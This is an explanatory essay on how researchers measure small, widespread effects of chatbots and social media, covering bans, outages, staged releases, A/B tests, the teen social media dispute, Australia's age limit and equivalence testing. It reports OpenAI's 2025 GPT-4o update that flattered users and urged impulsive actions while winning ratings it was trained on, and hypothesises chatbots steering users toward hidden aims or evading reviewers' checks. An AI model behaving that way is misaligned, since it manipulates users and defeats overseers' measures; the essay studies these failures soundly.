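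The 6.4% needs some scrutiny because it is an average over all Italian programmers in the data, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had relied on it and all of those stopped, each would have lost about 26% of their output. A loss that large could be possible, since Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. But Copilot still worked in Italy during the ban, and Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped when the ban began.

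Bonabi and colleagues also report that restoring access to ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. This is odd because their regression compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, when Italians also had ChatGPT. If only access had changed, the figure should be close to zero. Programmers may have been catching up on delayed reviews, or something else may have changed in Italy that spring.

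Both teams calculated their standard errors as if each programmer were an independent observation, but only one country had a ban. Anything else that affected Italian programmers in April 2023 would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for this by pretending that the ban had started a week earlier, and then that it had started in the week before Easter 2022. They found no effect either time. These results make an ordinary seasonal difference unlikely, but they don't rule out a one-off event that month.

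*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a tighter comparison, between Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same company and so had the same news to work from. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than their foreign counterparts, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text.

These studies measured output because GitHub and financial databases record it every day. None measured whether Italians became less lonely or changed their opinions. Four weeks would also have been a short time to detect such changes, because an accumulated effect that fades slowly would hardly have shrunk by then.

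### When the service goes down

Outages are much shorter, but they happen repeatedly and without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during them, according to an article by the researchers' university, SMU. The drop was larger for companies with news just before or during an outage, according to the abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This makes it more convincing that the outages reduced trading, because investors have most use for a quick summary when there is something new to read.

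Outages are not entirely random. Heavy use can bring a service down, and if that tends to happen on busy news days, when trading is also heavy, the true drop would be larger than 6%. A fault in shared internet infrastructure could also interrupt trading directly, in which case the true drop would be smaller.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% a year more than non-adopters, after adjusting for risk. Another version of the paper gives 2–4%. Funds choose whether to adopt AI, and better-run funds may do so sooner, so the paper also uses ChatGPT outages as a test. A 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, summarised in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), covers outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This matters because traders who lose one chatbot can switch to another.

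An outage shows what people do without a chatbot for a few hours, but it gives almost no evidence about beliefs or moods that have built up over months.

### Staged releases and unequal access

Companies sometimes create a natural experiment by launching a feature in some countries first. In late 2023, the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the countries over those weeks and found that the tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how the petitions fared. The study measured the effect of having access, whether or not a petitioner used the tool. This avoids comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't, but it dilutes the effect. If a fifth of petitioners used the tool, a 5%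 gain for each of them would appear as a 1% gain overall, so a null result could hide a modest benefit to users.

ChatGPT had no such delay. It opened to nearly everyone at once in November 2022. The exceptions included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which make poor comparisons because their governments restrict much else besides chatbots. Facebook took two and a half years to open to the public, while ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users within one year. Soon there may be almost no non-users to compare with, as in Rose's imaginary world where everyone smokes.

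When an AI system launches worldwide, researchers can compare things other than places. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compares words. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers combined other words with similar histories of use to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They estimated the effect as the gap between actual and estimated use that opened after the launch. They acknowledge that the method is weaker if ChatGPT changes all language, including the comparison words. To reduce this risk, they excluded close synonyms and any word that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely from the comparison.

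Age rules could provide another comparison. If a company closed a companion feature to under-18s, researchers could see whether 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds diverged afterwards, as they can with age limits on social media. The two groups would be similar, but they talk to each other, and teenagers can lie about their age.

Studies of bans and outages can also underestimate the effect of chatbots. If half the people who lose ChatGPT switch to a rival with the same effect, or get round the ban with a VPN, the estimate will be half the true size. Dividing the estimate by the share who stopped using chatbots would correct it, but researchers seldom know that share.

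The product also changes during the study. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within a year of its launch in May 2024, all under the same name. If an effect grew over that year, researchers could not tell whether it had built up in users or whether a later version was more harmful.

### Experiments inside a company

A company can avoid many of these problems with an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its product and compares the results. This comparison does not require the assumption of parallel trends. But it measures only the difference between the two versions, so it cannot detect a harm they share, and most A/B tests are too short to show whether an effect grows or fades.

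A holdout group can be used to measure effects that take time to appear. The company randomly keeps a small share of users off a change for months or years and compares them with everyone else. If OpenAI held back 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the group would have 12 million people. Usage records could then be used to detect a tiny change in time spent on ChatGPT. Measuring loneliness or trust in doctors would require a survey. If 1% of the holdout group answered, comparing their 120,000 replies with as many from other users would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.011 standard deviations. The respondents in the two groups would have to be similar, which is doubtful if the change itself affects who answers.

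Holdouts still miss effects that pass from person to person. A company could capture those by randomly assigning whole cities or regions, but its estimates would be much less precise. Suppose it surveyed 10,000 people in each of 100 regions, half of the regions had the new feature, and the correlation between two people in the same region was 0.01. The smallest effect the study could detect would be about 0.056 SD, ten times larger than if the company had assigned the same million people individually. Surveying more people in each region would hardly help, but adding regions or adjusting for each region's earlier scores would.

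An easier option is to randomise the order in which regions get a system whose launch would have been gradual anyway. The early and late regions would then be alike on average, which critics of the Facebook study did not think could be assumed there.

Companies have reasons to avoid experiments. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) gives the example of a call centre, whose value a firm could measure by blocking some customers from it, but this would annoy them. Similarly, if a new model turns out to be safer, a long holdout keeps some users on the less safe one. The company also has to keep the old model running.

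### A flattering update that passed its tests

A large randomised test can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April, and on 28 April it began a rollback that took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the users.

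The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used in training, so the company was judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had just trained the model to win. A test with a hundred times as many people would have measured their approval more precisely and made the case for launching look stronger. Users' ratings are a poor guide here, and the Claude study found that conversations with the potential to distort people's beliefs or judgement received more thumbs up than average.

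OpenAI says that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Testing each change separately cannot detect a combined effect. OpenAI also admitted, in its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to quit a job or cut off a relative may be pleased that afternoon but regret it three months later. A year-long holdout could detect this, but only if the company asked about jobs and relatives as well as ratings.

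OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each launch, and that doubts from expert testers can block a release even when A/B results look good. It may also let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers are probably more critical than the average user and may spot flattery sooner, but testing with them will not show how flattery affects people who welcome it.

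## What did the dispute over teenagers and social media settle?

Psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. It is the best-documented dispute about a small effect of a technology on very many people. Depression, self-harm and suicide became more common among American adolescents after 2012, roughly when smartphones did. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch think social media is a major cause. Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski, Candice Odgers and Christopher Ferguson think the evidence does not support such a strong claim.

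Haidt made his case to a wide audience in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. He recommends that parents withhold smartphones until age 14 and that schools ban phones during the school day, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* He argues that much of the harm is collective, because once most of a class is online, the other children are left out.

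Some sceptics still see risks in social media. A review by Odgers and a colleague, described in Boing Boing (2019), found that most of what happens online mirrors life offline, and that the risks are greater for children who already have mental health problems. Ferguson is more sceptical. In HeadTopics' *Divieti social in Australia*, an Italian news report, he calls the evidence of direct harm weak and says that stress at school and family life matter much more.

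### Thousands of analyses of the same surveys

The early evidence came mostly from large surveys that asked teenagers how they felt and how much time they spent on screens. Researchers can analyse such surveys in many ways. If a questionnaire has ten questions about well-being, a researcher can combine them into 1,023 scales by using any one question, any two, and so on. With five measures of screen time and two sets of background variables to adjust for, there are 10,230 possible analyses. A researcher who reports one of them may have picked it, perhaps without realising, because it gave a striking result.

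Orben and Przybylski addressed this problem in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) with specification curve analysis, which *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* explains as running the analysis with every combination of choices and reporting all the results. Researchers list the choices they consider defensible, run all the combinations or a large random sample of them, and sort the estimates from lowest to highest. They can then see whether the typical estimate is positive or negative, how much the estimates depend on particular choices, and whether the results differ from what they would expect if there were no relation.

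The surveys covered about 350,000 adolescents. Those who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. Przybylski said in an Oxford Internet Institute statement that knowing how long a teenager spent on devices would not help him much to predict their well-being. He and Orben concluded that the association was too small to justify a change in policy.

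Specification curve analysis makes it much harder to pick a convenient result, but it cannot show whether technology causes the lower well-being. If lonely teenagers spend more time online and no survey measured loneliness properly, all the analyses share the same bias. The method also gives each analysis equal weight, so many poor analyses can outweigh a few good ones.

Twenge thought this had happened. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, she objected that several studies reporting small associations had included television, which has a weaker link with well-being than digital media. Some had also adjusted for variables such as physical activity. If social media makes teenagers less active, and inactivity makes them unhappy, adjusting for activity removes part of the harm from the estimate. But if inactive teenagers spend more time online,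 failing to adjust would exaggerate the harm, and the surveys cannot show which is true.

In 2022, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues also used specification curve analysis, separating social media from other screen use and girls from boys. They found a clearly stronger association between social media use and poor mental health for girls, and it was stronger than the links between poor mental health and binge drinking or hard drug use. Both sides now used the same method on much the same data but disagreed about which analyses were defensible.

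### How 0.4% can be compatible with double the risk

The 0.4% is the square of a correlation of about 0.06. It describes how well screen time predicts differences between teenagers, not how many teenagers screen time harms.

A 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, gave a far more alarming figure. According to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban*, the advisory found that more than three hours of social media a day can double the risk of problems such as depression and anxiety.

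Heavy social media use can be associated with double the risk of a mental health problem and still explain very little of the variation in who has one. Suppose a fifth of teenagers are heavy users, and 6% of them have a serious mental health problem, compared with 3% of other teenagers. Heavy users then have double the risk, but heavy use explains only 0.4% of the variation in who has the problem. The share is small because 94% of heavy users do not have the problem, and two thirds of the teenagers who do are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would account for one in six cases, a population-attributable fraction of 16.7%.

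Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to the size of a public health problem. But the calculation does not show that heavy use causes any cases. The Surgeon General's figure came from a study that followed 6,595 American adolescents and adjusted for their earlier mental health. Even so, teenagers whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have spent more time online.

The two sides agree more on the shape of the relation. Twenge notes that teenagers who use no digital media are often slightly worse off than those who use it for about an hour a day, and that well-being then falls as use rises. According to Boing Boing, Przybylski and Netta Weinstein had likewise found that moderate use, about one to two hours on weekdays, was not intrinsically harmful but that heavier use could be. A straight line fitted to such a curve would understate the difference between light and heavy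 users. The curve would also appear if unhappy teenagers either avoided social media or used it heavily.

### What happens when people give up social media

Randomised trials avoid the problem of unhappy people choosing to use social media more. In the largest, run before the 2020 US presidential election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, working with Meta, which owns both platforms. They randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The control groups deactivated for only the first week.

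People who gave up Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better than the control group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who gave up Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. A simple two-group trial needs about 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, so smaller trials could easily have missed it.

The participants were adults, so the trial did not test the claim about teenagers. They also knew they had given up the product, and some may have felt better because they expected to. The true effect on them was probably too small for most people to notice.

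Smaller trials gave mixed results. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, researchers limited students to ten minutes of social media a day. The students switched to instant messaging, and their total time on devices did not fall. The researchers detected no change in the students' well-being or academic results. As with chatbots, the effect of such a limit depends on what people use instead.

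Researchers then disagreed about how to combine the trials. Ferguson published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He concluded that the experiments did not support the claim of harm. Rausch and Haidt argued that Ferguson's average mixed short trials with longer ones. People who give up social media for a few days may feel worse because they miss it, and Rausch and Haidt found benefits in the longer trials.

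Their explanation is plausible, but choosing how to divide the trials after seeing the results gives researchers another way to reach the answer they expect. Ferguson's average of 0.09 SD is larger than the 0.06 SD that Allcott and colleagues reported as an improvement, and its lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that the effect is zero. The disagreement was largely about whether to treat a small, imprecise estimate as no effect.

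### Quitting alone and quitting together

Even a perfect trial of quitting social media might not test Twenge and Haidt's claim. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that their claim is about the effects of joining social media as a teenager, whereas the published trials typically measure the effects of leaving it, often after years of use. If social media damaged someone's sleep or friendships at 13, quitting for six weeks at 20 might not repair them.

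The paper also distinguishes the effect of one person quitting from the effect of everyone quitting. A teenager who gives up Instagram still has friends who arrange parties on it, and an ordinary trial misses indirect effects like this. The Facebook college study captured some of them, but only among students in the early 2000s.

The paper recommends cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole schools or communities. These would need many more participants. If researchers surveyed 100 students in each school and the correlation between students at the same school were 0.02, detecting an effect of 0.06 SD with 80% power would take about 13,000 students per group, or 260 schools in total. Students would still have friends at other schools, some of whom could be in the other group.

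The collective argument makes the claim of harm harder to disprove, because its supporters can say that any trial of individuals that finds a small effect has missed the main one. The argument can still be tested. If it is right, people should benefit more when their whole school or country gives up social media than when they give it up alone.

### Official reviews of the same evidence

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Surgeon General as concluding that there was not enough evidence to determine whether social media was safe enough for children. Later in 2023 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescents' health at the population level.

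Both conclusions concern missing evidence, though newspapers could easily present them as opposite findings. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had shown that social media was safe, while the National Academies asked whether anyone had shown that it caused harm. Rose would have placed the burden of proof on those promoting something new. But taking social media away from teenagers who rely on it for friendship is also an intervention, so his rule doesn't clearly favour either side.

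The evidence has not changed much since. In 2026, Barnes and colleagues described it as largely correlational, with associations that are often weak and depend on the teenager, the content and how the teenager uses social media.

### Australia's age limit

Governments began restricting children's use of social media before researchers agreed on its effects. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) reports that seven countries have introduced restrictions for children and that 82% of Australian adults support Australia's.

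Australia's online safety regulator is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, gave shortly before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
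| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who did not know that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The evaluation detected no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or well-being. This result provides almost no evidence about whether social media harms them, because few stopped using it. The share with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If each child who lost an account had gained 0.1 SD in well-being, the average would have risen by only 0.01 SD. With its 1% significance threshold, and if a child's two scores had a correlation of 0.7, the evaluation would have had 80% power only for changes of about 0.09 SD or more.

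The survey also had no comparison group. Children reported doing more homework after the law, but the first survey took place near the end of the school year, which could explain the increase. Seasonal changes in mood could also have hidden an effect of the law.

Barnes and colleagues did have a comparison group. They followed 408 teenagers and used a regression discontinuity design, which here meant comparing those just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be much alike, except that the law covers only the younger one.

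The design needs many people close to the cut-off, but the main analysis of daily use included only 49 teenagers under 16 and 38 aged 16 or over. It estimated a difference in daily use of −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is wide enough to include almost any effect. Barnes and colleagues planned the study to detect a drop from 90% to 45% and acknowledge that modest but meaningful reductions are possible.

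Their descriptive figures are weak evidence of such a reduction. Daily use of social media fell from 77.7% to 69.3% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80.0% to 88.7% among those aged 16 or over. A difference-in-differences comparison gives an effect of about −17 percentage points, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and the younger teenagers may have become less willing to admit using social media. The estimate is still a reason not to read the published result as showing that the law did nothing.

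Weak enforcement explains much of the small change. Stanford's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* reports that 50.2% of the children who still had a restricted account said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Some children also moved to other services. The share using Pinterest, which the law did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, more teenagers reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more, so the early figures do not suggest a general move to chatbots.

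Whether teenagers comply with a ban also depends on what their peers do. In a survey by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, 2026), teenagers said they would comply only once two out of three of their peers had. They also saw those who complied as less popular. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%. If the collective account of harm is right, a ban that most children ignore could leave those who obey it feeling left out, without giving anyone the benefit of quitting together.

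The regulator plans to survey the families again in late 2026 and late 2027. These surveys can test the collective account only if enough children have lost access by then. The government has since doubled the maximum fine for companies that do not comply.

### Why the argument lasted

The two sides often measured different things. Twenge and Haidt worry about a rise in depression, self-harm and suicide, while many surveys and trials measure general well-being. A small fall in average well-being could come with many more suicides or no increase. Results also differ between people, as Beyens and colleagues found when they asked teenagers about their mood several times a day, so an average near zero doesn't rule out either side's view.

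Most studies also relied on teenagers' own estimates of their social media use. *Adolescents' online communication and well-being*, a study of Finnish adolescents, cites a review by Parry and colleagues which concluded that such estimates are not a valid substitute for objective measures. If reported use has a correlation of only 0.4 with actual use, and the errors are random, reported use would explain only 0.4% of the variation in well-being when actual use explains 2.5% (0.4² × 2.5%). Errors that are not random could make the association look stronger than it is, for example if depressed teenagers overestimate their time online.

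Even accurate measurements of screen time would not show what people were doing. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether a 12-year-old doing schoolwork on a computer for a few hours is comparable to one scrolling through social media at ten at night. The platforms hold records that could distinguish the two, but outside researchers have rarely had access to them. The 2020 election trial was so large partly because Meta took part.

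The two sides had not agreed on how small an effect would be too small to matter. Orben and Przybylski thought the effect they found did not justify a change in policy. The eSafety Commissioner found mostly small changes, between 0.09 and 0.27 standard deviations where they were significant, and argued that even small effects can be meaningful across large numbers of children. More data could have made these estimates more precise without resolving that disagreement.

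### What is settled and what is not

Neither side seriously disputes that teenagers who use social media heavily have somewhat worse mental health on average. The average association is small. The trials also make it unlikely that giving up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks greatly improves the average adult's mood. The best reading of the largest trial is a small average benefit, which could be larger for some people and absent for others.

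The evidence does not show whether social media caused a large part of the rise in teenage depression. The small effects found when individuals quit do not rule this out, because they don't include effects on whole groups or any lasting effects of starting young. But the fact that such effects are possible is not evidence that they are large. The case for a major collective effect rests mainly on the timing of the rise and on studies whose assumptions are open to question, such as the one of Facebook's arrival at colleges.

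No one has shown what a well-enforced age limit would do. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. Children who start later probably also differ in how their parents raise them, so simply comparing early and late starters would not settle the question.

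### What carries over to chatbots

In their paper on social media and AI, Li and colleagues use the dispute as a guide to what researchers should measure. They call the tendency to overlook slow harms "trajectory neglect". On this view, finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a chatbot's answers does not show that the chatbot is safe to use for years.

Researchers have studied how social media users' choices and the effects of what they see influence each other. Someone who is already anxious may seek out worrying posts, become more anxious and seek out more. A chatbot user's next question may also depend partly on the last answer. This feedback makes it hard to interpret a correlation between heavy use and poor mental health, such as the one in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial.

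Li and colleagues suggest that the feedback could be tighter with a chatbot than with a social media feed. A feed mostly selects and orders other people's posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to one person's latest objection. It can infer the person's worries from what they write, and a chatbot with memory can use those inferences again weeks later. People may also consult the same chatbot about work, health and relationships, so an inference made in one conversation can affect advice in another. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how the products work and offer no measurements showing that chatbots have larger effects.

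One mechanism that Li and colleagues want researchers to test begins with flattery. Agreeable answers from a chatbot might encourage someone in a family conflict to return and disclose more, and the chatbot could then use those disclosures to steer the person towards an aim it had not revealed. Li and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected people's advice seeking and their satisfaction with real social interactions, but no study has demonstrated the whole sequence.

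The size of the social media effects does not carry over to chatbots. A trial of leaving Facebook measures the effect of losing contact with friends as well as the feed, whereas a chatbot has no posts from friends. Social pressure to use a chatbot may therefore be weaker, although students may feel they must use one if their classmates do. The benefits also differ. Li and colleagues note that using an assistant may make someone more confident or less lonely, so a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm.

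Chatbot researchers have some advantages, since the records contain what people asked and what the chatbot answered. A company could therefore measure the kind of use as well as the time spent. Li and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one chatbot behaviour at a time, such as how it responds or what it remembers, and that measure participants before use begins and follow up after it ends.

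Li and colleagues also warn against rushing from a suspected mechanism to a remedy. One social media experiment found that exposure to opposing views could increase political polarisation, so a chatbot that started contradicting its users might make some of them more extreme. Detecting harmful patterns could also require companies to keep more of people's private conversations. Li and colleagues therefore want the evidence to be in proportion to the product, with far more required for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. They expect the main objection to be that long studies are costly and may delay useful products.

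## How small must an effect be before it can be ignored?

The dispute over social media lasted partly because nobody had agreed in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter. Researchers call the smallest effect that would matter for a decision the smallest effect size of interest. They have to set it before they see the data. Suppose a company finds that a new version of its chatbot makes users lonelier by 0.03 standard deviations (SD), with a 90% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.05 SD. If the company chose the limit afterwards, it could choose 0.06 SD and announce that the new version was safe. A critic with the same data could choose 0.02 SD and say that the company had failed to rule out harm.

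Researchers who haven't set a limit below which an effect can be ignored tend to treat a nonsignificant result as proof that there was no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result.

### Two one-sided tests

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough study can rule out effects beyond a stated limit. The usual method is an equivalence test made up of two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a limit δ, then measure the difference between the groups, D, and its standard error, SE. They first suppose that the true effect is as low as −δ and ask whether D is surprisingly far above that. Then they suppose that it is as high as +δ and ask whether D is surprisingly far below that:

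(D + δ) / SE must be above 1.645, and (D − δ) / SE must be below −1.645

Each test has a 5% error rate. If the data pass both, the researchers conclude that the effect lies between −δ and +δ.

Lakens works through a replication of a study in which people who had seen organic food judged other people's moral failings more harshly. In the replication, 95 people in the control group gave an average rating of 5.25 on a 7-point scale, and 89 people who had seen organic food gave 5.22. The limit was 0.384 points and the standard error was 0.132. The two test statistics are (0.03 + 0.384)/0.132, or about 3.1, and (0.03 − 0.384)/0.132, or about −2.7. The data pass both tests, so any effect is probably smaller than 0.384 points in either direction.

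Researchers can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits. Here the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.25. An effect can be significantly different from zero and still pass this check, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. This happens when a very large study measures a very small effect precisely.

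The test is expensive. For 80% power, if the true effect is zero, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ² ≈ 17.1 / δ²

people, where δ is in SD. The 1.28 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing. Showing that an effect is within 0.1 SD takes 1,713 people per group, and showing that it is within 0.02 SD takes about 42,800. If the true effect is 0.01 SD, halfway to that limit, the number rises to about 124,000. A researcher who cares only about harm can skip the test for benefit, which reduces the requirement to about 12.4/δ² when the true effect is zero.

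With 100 people per group, roughly the size of the trial in which students chatted with an AI friend, researchers have 80% power to show that an effect is within the limit only if the limit is about 0.41 SD or wider. A pass also applies only to the outcomes they measured. A chatbot that changed loneliness by less than 0.02 SD could still have changed how much its users trusted doctors.

### Four ways to choose the limit

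Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for choosing a threshold could use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. This reflects what a study can achieve, but it would be a bad rule for product safety, because a company could raise its threshold by recruiting fewer people.

One alternative threshold is the smallest change that people notice. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients who mark their back pain on a 100 mm line say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" once the mark has moved by about 9 mm. Anvari and Lakens used a similar method to estimate the smallest change in mood that people regard as meaningful. The method assumes that a change matters only if the person can feel it. That is reasonable for pain, but people may not notice that their opinions have moved, and nobody can feel a risk of illness rise from 10 to 11 in 100,000.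 Slow changes are also easy to miss. A shift of 0.01 SD a week would add up to about half an SD in a year if none of it faded.

A second option is to compare the product with one that people already accept. Drug regulators do this when a company wants to sell a copy of an existing medicine. The company typically compares how much of each drug reaches the blood, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A chatbot company could similarly compare its rate of harmful health answers with that of a web search. This assumes that people accepted the older product because its harm was tolerable, and not because nobody had measured it. The benchmark must also stay fixed. If each new version of a chatbot could be 5% worse than the one before, the chatbot could be 63% worse than the original after ten updates.

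A third way to set the limit is to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose a fix would cost $30 million a year and a regulator is willing to spend $300,000 to prevent one severe case. The fix is worthwhile if it prevents more than 100 cases a year, so 100 is the limit. This method requires somebody to put a price on a severe case, and the company that would pay for the fix usually supplies the estimate of its cost. It also ignores who gains and who suffers.

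Regulators of dangerous industries often set a limit on each person's risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 a year as the most an activity should normally impose on a member of the public. US regulators also use "one in a million", but often for the added risk of cancer over a lifetime. If that risk is spread evenly over 70 years, the US threshold is 70 times stricter than 1 in a million a year.

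| Limit on each person's risk | Expected cases among 10,000 neighbours of a factory | Expected cases among 1.2 billion chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 a year | 120,000 a year |
| 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100 years | 1,200 a year |
| 1 in a million over a lifetime | 1 in 7,000 years | about 17 a year |

These limits protect individuals, but they limit total harm only when few people are exposed. They also have to apply to the people most at risk, because an average risk of 1 in a million could mean that one user in a thousand faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest face none.

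### When nobody notices but the total is large

All the methods that consider one person at a time can miss effects that add up to many cases among a billion users. Suppose a company runs an equivalence test with 42,800 people per group and shows that its chatbot changes anxiety by less than 0.02 SD. No user would notice a change that small. But if anxiety scores follow a normal curve and everyone's score rose by 0.02 SD, about 110,000 more of the 1.2 billion users would be over 3 SD above the original average. The drug regulators' rule has the same weakness if a company applies it to risk. A 25% rise in an illness that affects 10 in 100,000 people a year would mean 30,000 extra cases a year among those users.

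An alternative is to choose the tolerable total first and work backwards:

limit per interaction = tolerated total / (users × interactions per user)

If 100 extra severe cases a year were tolerable among 1.2 billion users, the limit on added risk would be about 8 in 100 million per user per year. If each user had 300 interactions a year, the limit would be about 3 in 10 billion per interaction.

No trial can test a limit that low. Even if the illness never occurred without a chatbot, researchers would have to follow 36 million users for a year and find no cases. If the illness already affected 10 in 100,000 people a year, a one-sided test would need about 180 billion people per group, more than 20 times the world's population.

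The limit per interaction also assumes that every interaction is equally risky. If only 1 in 1,000 could cause a severe case, the limit for those would be about 3 in 10 million. That is still far too low for a trial to detect, but a company would know which interactions to examine.

### Measuring a step on the way to harm

A company can instead measure a more common event that comes before the harm. If the share that OpenAI estimated in 2025 still holds, about 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of suicidal planning, or about 94 million user-weeks a year. Suppose that one in 10,000 dangerous answers to these users leads to a severe case that would not otherwise have happened. A limit of 100 such cases a year would then allow a million dangerous answers, or about one for every 94 user-weeks (1.1%).

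Reviewers could check this by reading the conversations from 10,000 randomly chosen user-weeks. If they found dangerous answers in 50, they could be confident that the rate was below 0.7%.

But the figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption that the review cannot test. A rate of 0.5% would mean about 470,000 dangerous answers a year. If 1 in 10,000 of them led to a severe case, there would be 47 cases, well under the limit. If 1 in 1,000 did, there would be 470, but the reviewers would have read the same conversations. To estimate how often dangerous answers lead to severe cases, researchers need evidence about what happened to people afterwards, such as linked medical records.

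The intermediate outcome can also improve while the harm gets worse, as seems to have happened with the cholesterol drug clofibrate. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide might give no dangerous answers, but some people in crisis might close it and talk to nobody. The intermediate outcome is also likely to become a less reliable measure once a company trains its model to score well on it, because the model may learn to avoid the phrases reviewers look for while giving much the same advice. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on users' ratings after OpenAI added such ratings to its training. Companies therefore need to keep checking the intermediate outcome against actual harm, even if only roughly.

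### The psychologists' debate

Psychologists have argued for decades about when to take small effects seriously. Prentice and Miller, in *When small effects are impressive* (1992), argued that a small effect can be important if a minimal intervention produced it or the outcome is very hard to change. By that reasoning, a single sentence from a chatbot would be impressive if it changed how even a few people voted. This argument is about how powerful the underlying process is, and it doesn't show how much harm the process does in total.

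Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, are more concerned with the long run. They cite Robert Abelson's calculation that a baseball player's skill has a correlation of only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. But a player has about 550 turns in a season, and a team of players with high batting averages is likely to reach the playoffs, while a team with low averages risks coming last. They also imagine a consultant choosing which of two television advertisements to show to 30 million people, when the advertisements' effectiveness differs by a correlation of 0.05. That difference is about 0.1 SD, enough to change the answers of about 1.2 million viewers if opinion were evenly divided and the effect were as large outside the laboratory.

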